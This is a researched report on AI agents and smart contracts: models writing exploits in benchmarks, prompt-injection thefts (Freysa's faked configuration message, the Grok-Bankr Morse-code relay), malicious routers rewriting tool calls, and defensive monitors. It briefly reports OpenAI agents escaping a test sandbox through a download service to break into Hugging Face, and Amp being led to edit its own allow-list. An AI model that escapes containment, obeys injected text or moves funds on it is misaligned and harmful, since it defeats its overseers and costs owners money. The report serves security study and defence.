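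The models produced nearly 1,000 candidate contracts. Migliaccio and colleagues removed duplicates, then checked whether each contract compiled and ran, whether the model had followed the rules, whether the contract still did its original job, and whether the intended flaw was present. Only 32 contracts passed, covering 25 types of flaw. The paper gives the survival rate as 16.58 per cent, which matches 32 out of 193, so the rate probably excludes duplicates. About 3 per cent of all the candidates passed.

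Candidates most often failed because the change broke the contract's original function. Most successes were in simple contracts and involved flaws that needed only a small local change. As with RedCodeAgent's targets, getting a model to write unsafe code didn't guarantee the code would work as intended.

This low rate is weak evidence of how hard it would be to get a working malicious contract from a model, because a thief can add as many functions as they like, needs only one success and can discard the failures. It does mean that researchers building a test set can't assume a flaw is present just because they asked a model to insert it.

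## Exploits written by language models

An exploit is a set of transactions that uses a flaw in a contract to take its money. Someone who gets a model to write a working exploit doesn't need to deceive a reviewer or a signing agent. In simulations published between July 2025 and March 2026, models took money from more than half of the flawed contracts in some tests and from none in another. Much of that difference probably comes from the money and tools the testers gave the models. Reviewers can also have models write exploits to test a claim that a contract is safe.

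### Simulating a theft

The tester first copies a blockchain as it stood at a chosen block, usually just before a real attack. This private copy, called a fork, has the same contracts, balances and prices that the real attacker faced, and transactions on it do not affect the real chain. The agent receives the address of the target contract, usually with its source code, and tools for reading stored values, compiling Solidity and sending transactions. It writes an exploit, runs it on the fork, reads the error messages and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time or attempts.

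The strictest tests measure only whether an exploit makes money. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) give their agent, A1, large reserves of the main currencies before each run. Afterwards, a program sells any surplus tokens and buys back any that the agent is short of. If the agent holds B₀(t) of token t before the run and B₁(t) after it, the run succeeds only if B₁(t) ≥ B₀(t) for every token. The profit is the increase in the chain's native currency. The agent therefore can't count a gain in one token while ignoring a loss in another.

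*Prompt to Pwn* uses a looser test. An exploit succeeds if it breaks a general safety rule for the type of flaw it targets, such as the rule that nobody's balance should rise without permission. Passing the test confirms that the flaw is real but not that anyone could profit from it.

### Which flaws models can exploit

*Prompt to Pwn* presents ReX, a framework that removes the comments from a contract and asks a model to write an exploit and a program to test it. If the code fails, ReX sends the errors back to the model for correction. The researchers tested five models on small contracts from a standard collection, which they had converted to a newer version of Solidity. They assumed that the attacker has the source code and some indication of where the flaw is, so the results are better evidence of how well models exploit known flaws than of how well they find them.

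The last column of the table combines the published counts for all five models.

| Type of flaw | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All five models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | 13 of 14 | 76% |
| Reliance on the block's timestamp | 3 of 5 | 64% |
| Denial of service (blocking a contract's normal use) | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| Reentrancy | 18 of 30 | 47% |
| Access control | 10 of 18 | 47% |
| Failure to check whether a call succeeded | 17 of 30 | 45% |
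| Predictable random numbers | 5 of 7 | 43% |
| Front-running (acting ahead of someone else's transaction) | 3 of 4 | 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, exploiting 73 of 114 contracts, or 64 per cent. The published average of 67.3 per cent is higher because it gives each type of flaw equal weight. Arithmetic errors were the easiest to exploit, probably because they follow a fixed pattern and rarely involve other contracts. The rates for the four rarest types are based on only four to seven contracts each.

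Most failures were programming mistakes. Errors in the Solidity code caused 42 per cent of failures and faulty test programs another 33 per cent, while only 10 per cent came from misunderstanding the contract's state or logic. When ReX allowed up to four rounds of correction, overall success rose from 27 to 58 per cent. Models that write better code should therefore succeed more often, even if they understand contracts no better.

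The researchers also collected 38 real incidents from 2021 to 2025 and tested models on the original contracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four working exploits, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 produced one each. The models mostly attacked a single contract, whereas human experts combined several. In one case, an old and a new lending pool shared a vault, and the expert exploited an inconsistency between the two pools. The model's exploit worked within one contract and did not use the inconsistency. In another case, the model created unbacked tokens but, unlike the expert, never exchanged them for anything valuable.

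### Real attacks and repeated attempts

A1 does better on real incidents, partly because it has more help. One of its six tools finds the current code behind a proxy, and another removes comments and unused code. The agent also gets a ready-made program for trading tokens, so it doesn't have to work out how to convert its proceeds into ether. Gervais and Zhou tested six models on 36 attacks from April 2021 to April 2025. Each model had two runs per attack and could execute up to five versions of its exploit in each run.

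Each of the 36 attacks had 12 runs. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the attacks (72 per cent), but only 124 of the 432 runs succeeded (29 per cent). The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54 per cent of its runs. Five of the 26 successful attacks earned almost nothing, so a thief would have had no reason to use them, but the researchers confirmed by hand that they involved the real flaw.

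A1 and fuzzers, conventional programs that try huge numbers of transactions, seem to complement each other. On 27 attacks from a benchmark called VERITE, A1 succeeded on 17 and an established fuzzer, ItyFuzz, on 10. VERITE's own fuzzer solved all 27, but the benchmark contains only cases that it had solved. A1 was better at attacks that needed two accounts to act together or a specially written helper contract. Fuzzers search more systematically, which helps when an exploit depends on exact amounts or timing.

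### Attacks that the models could not have memorised

Most of these incidents happened before the models finished training, so a model might have read an account of the attack. In a study Anthropic published in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a larger benchmark that can help check for this. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has 60 minutes per attempt and succeeds if it finishes with at least 0.1 more of the chain's own currency than it started with. The threshold excludes tiny trading profits that don't depend on a flaw.

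With eight attempts each, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34 contracts (56 per cent) that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 that were attacked after its own training data ended. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a model that relied mainly on remembered attacks should have done much worse on the newer contracts.

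The researchers then looked for flaws that nobody had reported. On 3 October 2025, they ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 once each on a copy of Binance Smart Chain, an Ethereum-compatible network. The targets were 2,849 recently deployed token contracts with published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Both agents found two such flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards also increased the user's balance. The other contract didn't check who was entitled to collect certain fees.

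Four days after the agent found the second flaw, an attacker used it on the real chain to take about $1,000. The researchers couldn't reach the first contract's developers, but an anonymous volunteer moved the money in that contract to safety and returned it to its owners.

After $3,476 in GPT-5 usage costs, the scan made a profit of only $218, or about eight cents per contract scanned. If someone else had got to either flaw first, the scan would have lost money. However, the researchers used only simple filters to choose contracts, and a more selective attacker could spend less. The number of tokens needed for a successful exploit also fell by about two-thirds over four generations of Claude models.

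Gervais and Zhou express the economics of such a scan in a formula. The expected profit per contract is

Π = ρ × P × S × R − C

where ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, P is the chance of finishing before someone else attacks, S is the chance that the agent succeeds on a flawed contract, R is the average revenue and C is the cost of one analysis. They assume that ρ could be as low as 0.1 per cent. The Anthropic scan found flaws in 0.07 per cent of its contracts, which is close to that, though it must have missed some. With so few worthwhile targets, the cost of checking harmless contracts largely determines whether scanning pays.

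### What simulated revenue overstates

The most widely quoted result from Xiao, Killian and colleagues is that simulated revenue from exploits doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, rising from about $5,000 to $4.6 million. These figures include only exploits of contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended.

The share of contracts exploited rose from 2 to 56 per cent. At a steady growth rate, that share would have doubled about every two and a half months, roughly half as fast as revenue. The rest of the increase in revenue depends heavily on which contracts the models exploited. Two flaws account for 92 per cent of the $4.6 million, leaving about $370,000 for the other 17. The researchers found that an exploit's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held and little on how complex the code was. A model that solves one of the two valuable cases can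 therefore look many times more dangerous than a model that solves a different case of equal difficulty.

A1's revenue is just as concentrated. One attack from 2021 supplies $8.59 million of its $9.33 million, which is also 92 per cent.

The researchers prefer dollars to success rates because two successful exploits can take very different amounts. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked every trading pool that the flaw affected. A success rate would hide this difference in skill. But this one contract appears to account for nearly all of Opus's $3.7 million total.

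The simulation also makes theft easier than it would be in practice:

- The researchers gave the agents contracts that attackers had already robbed, so the agents didn't have to search for a target.
- Each agent started with a million units of the chain's own currency. A real attacker can often borrow large sums for the length of a transaction, but has to build the loan into the exploit.
- No rival copied the exploit and ran it first, and no developer paused the contract.
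- The totals combine the best results from several attempts and several models.

In another respect, the total may be too low, because it omits flaws that no one had exploited. The researchers call $4.6 million a lower bound on the possible economic harm, but it better describes what these agents could have taken if they had reached the contracts before the actual thieves. The researchers also say that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. Their benchmark excludes thefts through stolen keys or social engineering, so that claim applies only to attacks on flawed code. They expect the doubling to level off eventually.

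### From 71 per cent to zero

EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, includes a separate exploit test. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on this test, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released just over six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gave GPT-5.3-Codex's score as 72 per cent when the benchmark launched with 120 flaws. OpenAI's announcement now lists 117 flaws.

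Only 24 of those flaws are in the exploit test, so each counts for about four percentage points. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test in March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41 and 50 per cent, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61.1 per cent, and fully completed nine of the 16 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores differed by more than 20 points between two tests, which is a reason to treat small differences between models as noise.

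OpenAI and its partners concluded that agents have more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them. In their experiments, hints from people raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent. Peng and colleagues dispute this conclusion because their best agent detected 65 per cent of the flaws behind 22 recent thefts. No agent could exploit any of those flaws.

This zero is hard to reconcile with the SCONE-bench results, where the older Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 real contracts it couldn't have seen in training. The newer thefts may have been harder, but nearly all the agents found the flaw in six of them. If exploiting such flaws is usually easy, at least a few attempts should have worked.

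Differences in set-up are a more likely explanation. SCONE-bench gave its agents a large starting balance, a list of token balances and a tool for finding the best way to trade. A1's agents had similar help, and SCONE-bench also allowed eight attempts. Peng and colleagues required their agents to look up the chain's state and prepare the necessary tokens themselves. Many of these agents gave up after failed transactions, or couldn't combine loans, permissions and trades in the right order. Settling the question would require running the same agents on the same thefts under both sets of conditions.

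Until then, neither result is a good estimate of the danger from a real attacker. Someone with some experience of smart contracts could supply the loan and trading code that the agents lacked, and SCONE-bench is closer to that situation. The zero result is a better guide to what a beginner could do by giving an agent a contract and waiting.

All of these scores are for models released by February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classifies the GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Neither finding is specific to smart contracts, but both give reason to expect that newer models would score higher on these tests.

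### Models and real thefts

Language models can write exploits in simulations, but that doesn't show that thieves are using them to do it. The strongest evidence of this would be logs from the attacker's computer or a report from the model's developer. An investigator's inference from the code or the timing of an attack would be weaker, and press speculation weaker still.

None of the benchmark studies identifies a theft in which a model is known to have written the exploit. The attacker who took the $1,000 in fees acted independently of the researchers, and nobody knows how the attacker found the flaw. Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe the theft of more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer in November 2025, but they don't attribute it to a model. They presume that skilled people carried out the attacks of 2025. A developer's report describes the GTG-1002 espionage campaign,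 but that wasn't a theft from a smart contract.

An exploit's author is hard to identify from the code because compilation removes many of the clues. In the A1 tests, a typical exploit by o3-pro had 147 lines of code and 80 lines of comments. An investigator might recognise that style in a source file, but the attacker normally leaves only bytecode on the chain. Even a recognisable style wouldn't show whether the model found the flaw or only tidied up a person's code.

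### Attempting a theft as part of a review

Before approving a contract, a reviewing agent can use the same methods to check its verdict by trying to steal the contract's funds on a private copy of the chain. As with any execution test, comments and forged audits can't change the outcome.

Exploit results are reliable only if the test for success is sound. Two of the EVMbench flaws that OpenZeppelin rejected came with demonstrations that appeared to work. One read a balance during a transaction, before the contract had updated it. According to OpenZeppelin, the contract would have reversed the whole transaction if anyone had tried to withdraw more than they owned. The other relied on an arithmetic error that older versions of Solidity allow, but the contract used a newer version that blocks it. Running each attack against the contract as compiled and checking the final balances would have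 exposed both mistakes.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. Suppose one in ten contracts under review has an exploitable flaw, and an agent exploits such flaws in 54 per cent of runs, as o3-pro did in the A1 tests. After one failed run, the chance of a flaw falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 × 0.46 ÷ (0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9), or about 5 per cent. A second failure lowers it only to about 4 per cent, because the agent tends to fail on the same contracts each time. With two runs, o3-pro exploited 64 per cent of the contracts, compared with the 79 per cent expected if the runs were independent. If the agent does as badly as those in the test on 22 recent thefts, a failure is almost no evidence that the contract is safe.

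To test whether a contract is malicious, the agent has to act as the owner instead of an outsider. Gervais and Zhou exclude attacks that need administrator permissions, so A1 could fail to empty the vault containing the `rebalance` function, even though the owner can do it with one call. Profit is then the wrong measure, because an honest owner may also be entitled to profit from fees. A better test is to deposit money from a separate account, let the agent do anything the owner could do, and see whether the depositor can still withdraw the money.

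Misleading material can still affect the search for an exploit, even if it can't fake the result. *Prompt to Pwn* tested this with 16 contracts that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 had already exploited. After the researchers added decoys, code that looked flawed but wasn't, Gemini exploited 12 and GPT-4.1 exploited 11. When they combined decoys with more complex structure and unusual syntax, Gemini exploited seven and GPT-4.1 exploited six. Part of the drop could be chance, because the researchers chose contracts where an earlier attempt had worked, and a repeat attempt can fail even on unchanged code.

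The researchers suggest that honest developers use these measures to slow down attackers, but stress that they don't repair the flaw. The measures also have a serious drawback for anyone who relies on review, because they make an honest contract harder to check and harder to tell apart from a scam. Schefold's malicious contracts use similar techniques to hide the code that drains funds.

It is best to try to exploit a contract before it holds any money, because after that an attacker may get there first. Gervais and Zhou could date the flaws behind 19 real attacks, and about half of those flaws had been on the chain for more than 24 days before anyone exploited them. A week's delay in starting the analysis cuts o3-pro's chance of finding an exploit in time from 46.5 to 21.0 per cent. Their abstract exaggerates this effect by comparing 86 to 89 per cent for immediate analysis with 6 to 21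 per cent after a week's delay. The first range is only the chance of finishing in time, while the second also includes the chance that the agent finds an exploit at all.

Gervais and Zhou estimate that scanning becomes profitable for an attacker once an exploit is worth about $6,000, but for a defender only at about $60,000. A tenfold gap would arise if defenders earned a reward of a tenth of the money they protected. This is a problem for independent researchers who search other people's contracts for rewards, but not for developers testing their own contract or depositors about to put $50,000 into one, since they would bear the loss themselves. An average o3-pro run costs $3.59, so even a small chance of catching a flaw would justify the cost for them.

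## Incidents involving deployed agents

Outside the laboratory, the clearest cases of text misleading an agent into giving up money are a public game in November 2024 and a theft in May 2026. In both, the agent made an ordinary transfer, and the attacker did not need an exploit or a stolen key. News reports described a second theft in May 2026 as the same kind of attack, but the evidence for that is poor. None of these cases involves an agent approving a malicious contract.

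### Freysa

Freysa was an agent with a wallet, and its published instructions forbade it to release the money. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's code, describes a game in which players paid to send the agent messages and tried to persuade it to transfer the money. The model decided whether to call the transfer tool. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78 per cent with each message up to a cap of $4,500, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the prize.

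An agent holding a prize of 13.19 ether, about $47,000, rejected 481 messages from players trying to win it, including one that said the agent would "transcend mere compliance" by paying. The 482nd message, from a user called p0pular.eth, succeeded without asking for the prize. The Decoder reports that it was formatted as configuration instructions and redefined the agent's "approveTransfer" function as one that handled incoming payments. The player then announced a $100 deposit. The agent called the function to accept the deposit and sent out its whole balance.

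The message combined a faked format with a false claim, and the model accepted both. The entire balance was lost because the function could send all of it with only the model's approval. A conventional program could have caught the mistake by testing the call on a private copy of the chain, which would have shown the money leaving.

The aim of the game was to win the money, and the winner kept it. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* calls this the "first game", but it isn't clear what the operators changed in the agent afterwards.

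One of the 482 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 0.2 per cent. Unlike most attackers, the 195 participants had to pay a rising fee for each message, which gave them a reason to be selective. By the published formula, the winning message would have cost about $420, so a message at that price was worth sending only if it had at least a 0.9 per cent chance of winning $47,000. The Decoder says that fees eventually reached $4,500, but under the formula they wouldn't reach that cap until nearly 800 messages had been sent.

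### Grok and Bankr

Bankr carries out cryptocurrency trades and transfers in response to plain-language requests, including public posts on X addressed to its bot. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on X.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft, partly from statements by the Bankr developer 0xDeployer:

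1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly widened the transfers it could make. CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token there, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker sent it.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it.
3. Grok's public reply contained the translation, a plain-English request for Bankr's bot to send tokens.
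4. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, to the attacker's address.

The transfer is visible on the blockchain, and Bankr's bot reported it on 4 May. The evidence that the attacker's post used Morse code is weaker, because the post no longer exists and accounts of the incident rely on other people's descriptions of it.

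Grok only translated a message, so the attack didn't need to deceive it. Bankr's bot correctly identified the reply as coming from the account that owned the wallet. But anyone on X can get Grok to post text, so obeying Grok's posts let strangers spend from its wallet. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks confuse access to a tool, such as a payment function, with authorisation to use it. Bankr's bot made a similar mistake when it treated a post from Grok's account as authorisation to spend.

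0xDeployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that the team would discuss the rest with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The recovery therefore depended on the attacker's cooperation.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one model could not pass malicious instructions to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent. After the theft, they added a stronger block and reminded wallet owners of existing controls. These included restrictions on API keys (the credentials that other programs use to access the service) and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X.

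Of these controls, only the switch applies to this attack, because the order arrived as a reply on X. But the account owner has to use it, and Bankr creates wallets for accounts whose owners may never have asked for one.

### The 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It suspended swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to refund all losses. The total loss is uncertain. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) estimates it at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000.

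Both outlets suggest the attacker again went through Grok, citing Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist. But Yu's post, which The Merkle reproduces, attributes the explanation to a reply from @bankrbot. That account also posts the bot's automated answers, so a language model may have made up the explanation. Yu added only that the attack seemed to target Grok and Bankr's bot.

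Some evidence suggests stolen keys instead. The entrepreneur Austen Allred, one of the victims, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to set up new wallets with new recovery phrases on a clean device and check their computers for malware. That advice makes most sense if private keys had leaked, though a cautious company might give it anyway.

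The method used in the first theft also doesn't explain how the attacker could have emptied other people's wallets. Grok's reply could move Grok's tokens because it came from the account that owned them. To take Allred's ether the same way, the attacker would have needed Bankr to accept an order from Grok to move someone else's money, despite the block its developers had added earlier that month. The cause is unknown, so this is not a second confirmed theft by prompt injection.

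### Routers that alter the model's answer

An attacker positioned between an agent and its model can change what the agent does without manipulating the model. Many developers reach models through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several providers from one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a router normally handles every prompt, answer and tool call in readable form. A malicious router can therefore replace a harmless command from the model with the attacker's own, which the agent's software then runs as if the model had written it.

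In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones, and found that one paid and eight free routers inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers used cloud-service credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one used a planted private key to steal ether belonging to the researchers. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a detailed account of the study, Crosley (2026) puts that loss at under $50.

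The nine routers that carried out attacks were about 2 per cent of the 428 in the study, but this isn't an estimate for routers in general, because most of the 428 came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and the study left out private business services. The study may also have missed some attacks, because two of the nine routers hid theirs. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when an agent was running commands without human approval on projects in either of two programming languages.

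Sessions that approve tool calls automatically seem to be common among router users. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, which other services then used to carry real traffic. Of the 440 sessions they observed from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 401 approved every tool call automatically. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) also identifies this as the mode in which router attacks are particularly effective.

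Liu and colleagues tested a filter on the user's computer that blocked downloads from unlisted sites and installations of unlisted packages. It stopped every attack in the basic test and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time.

The researchers would prefer model providers to sign their answers so that the agent's software could detect changes, but they found no major provider that does. Signing wouldn't protect a private key in an agent's request, because the router reads the request before the provider does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside sealed hardware instead.

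### No documented loss from an approved contract

None of these accounts describes a loss that followed a language model's approval of malicious contract code. Such losses may still have happened without being identified, since the blockchain records an investor's deposit but not whether a chatbot's verdict prompted it.

The closest case involves JaredFromSubway, a bot that profits from the order in which transactions are processed. Published accounts don't describe it as a language model. According to Halborn's *Month in Review Top DeFi Hacks of June 2026* (2026), attackers used fake tokens and trading pools to get the bot to grant allowances to contracts they controlled. The security company BlockSec reports that the bot neither checked whether those contracts had used their allowances nor cancelled what was left. The attackers later used the accumulated allowances to take about $15 million.

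BlockSec warns that bots should treat unknown contracts as hostile even when a simulated trade looks profitable. The same applies to agents that use execution tests. A simulation that ends with the trade can show a profit but miss a later theft through a remaining allowance, so the test should include what the contract could do with that allowance.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, argues that developers should assume the model can be misled. A conventional program outside the model, called a reference monitor, should check every action against an explicit policy before it runs. The paper proposes three mechanisms:

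- Separating instructions from data prevents text that the agent reads from acting as a command.
- Least privilege gives the agent only the permissions that its current task requires.
- Information flow control labels data by its source and restricts where the data can go and which actions it can influence.

The paper examines 11 attacks on agents. Its summary table lists an information-flow failure in all 11 and a least-privilege failure in six. The mechanisms also apply to the cases above, although none of the 11 attacks is a theft from a wallet.

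| Case | Separating instructions from data | Least privilege | Information flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Could have stopped the fake configuration, but not every false claim by a player | A transfer limit would have reduced the loss | Could have stopped players' text from triggering a transfer, which would have ended the game |
| Grok and Bankr | Little help, because Grok only translated and Bankr's bot is meant to obey posts | A recipient list would have stopped the transfer | Would have worked if the text had kept its "from a stranger" label |
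| 14 Bankr wallets | No help if the thief had the keys | Helps against stolen keys only if the blockchain enforces the limits | No help once the thief had the keys |
| Routers that alter tool calls | No help, because the change comes after the model's answer | Limits what the altered call can do | Helps if the software treats unsigned calls as untrusted |
| Router that stole a key | No help | Reduces the loss if the key controls little money | Could have kept the key out of the traffic |

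The Grok theft shows why separating instructions from data isn't enough. Grok handled the Morse code as data to translate, and the text became an instruction only when Bankr's bot read it, so a perfect boundary inside Grok would not have prevented the theft. The paper acknowledges that malicious data can still affect an agent that never follows outside instructions, for example by changing the details of a tool call.

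Information flow control fits this theft better, but nobody knows how to track labels precisely through a language model. Because the model mixes all its inputs, the safe assumption is that its output carries all their labels. Grok regularly answers strangers, so this rule would mark all its replies as coming from strangers. The block that Bankr's developers left out would have had much the same effect. It would also have stopped any genuine order from Grok's owner, but it would have prevented the theft.

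Freysa illustrates a difficulty with least privilege. The operators could have protected the money by removing the transfer tool, but then nobody could have won. Most wallet agents have to make some payments, and their owners describe which ones in ordinary language. The paper treats translating these wishes into an exact policy as an unsolved problem. It also argues against relying on a second language model as the monitor, since an attacker could mislead that one too.

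The router study supports the paper's main argument. A monitor on the user's computer checks the action about to run, so it works the same way whether an attacker misled the model or a router changed the model's answer.

According to the paper, training can greatly reduce successful attacks, but a model's behaviour can vary between runs and attackers can keep adjusting their text. This answers the common objection that better training alone will make models robust enough. The opposite objection is that no outside control will contain a sufficiently capable model.

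For the second objection, the paper discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents couldn't reach the internet directly, so they sent their requests through a shared service for downloading software, which could. The paper attributes the incident to incomplete controls rather than to containment itself. That reading is reasonable, but developers often learn that a control is incomplete only when something gets past it. Bankr's block was also a control outside the model, and a rewrite removed it. A routine test that sent the new agent a harmless order through Grok would have revealed that the block was missing.

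### Spending limits and allow-lists

The simplest rules a monitor can enforce on a wallet are a spending limit and an allow-list of the recipients, contracts or functions that the agent may use. CryptoSlate recommends enforcing both in code outside the model, where false memories like those in CrAIBench can't override them, and sending anything outside those rules to a human.

A spending limit reduces the value of each attack. If each message has a 0.5 per cent chance of emptying a $10,000 wallet, the first message is worth $50 to the attacker on average. A limit of $500 a day cuts that to $2.50, which is still more than a reply costs. If the owner takes three days to notice a successful attack, the loss could reach about $1,500.

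The limit also has to count allowances as well as outgoing payments. It is safer to count the full allowance as spent and cancel any unused part after the trade, which would have addressed the weakness in JaredFromSubway. Tokens need a price too, because a limit set only in ether wouldn't have applied to Grok's DRB. Estimates of what those tokens were worth differed by $45,000.

A recipient allow-list would have blocked both the Freysa and Bankr transfers, unless the attacker's address was already on the list. Allow-lists work less well for an agent that trades new tokens, because each token has its own contract. BlockSec suggests checking a fingerprint of the contract's code. For a proxy, the fingerprint must also cover the code it forwards calls to. Neither rule replaces a code review, because an owner who wants to deposit in a malicious vault will add it to the list.

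Two of the attacks described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* got past allow-lists in coding agents. In one, injected text led the agent Amp to edit its own settings file, which let the attacker add commands to the allow-list. In the other, Claude Code's allow-list included a network command that seemed harmless but could send secrets to an outside server. A wallet's allow-list should therefore be stored where the agent can't change it. The owner also needs to know everything an approved function can do, since some functions can forward tokens to any address.

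A spending limit is hardest to bypass when the contract that holds the funds enforces it, blocking payouts above a set daily total. The limit then also applies to a thief who steals the agent's key. Such a limit could have reduced the losses from the 14 Bankr wallets, whether the attacker used a prompt or a stolen key, if the attacker didn't also have the key needed to raise the limit.
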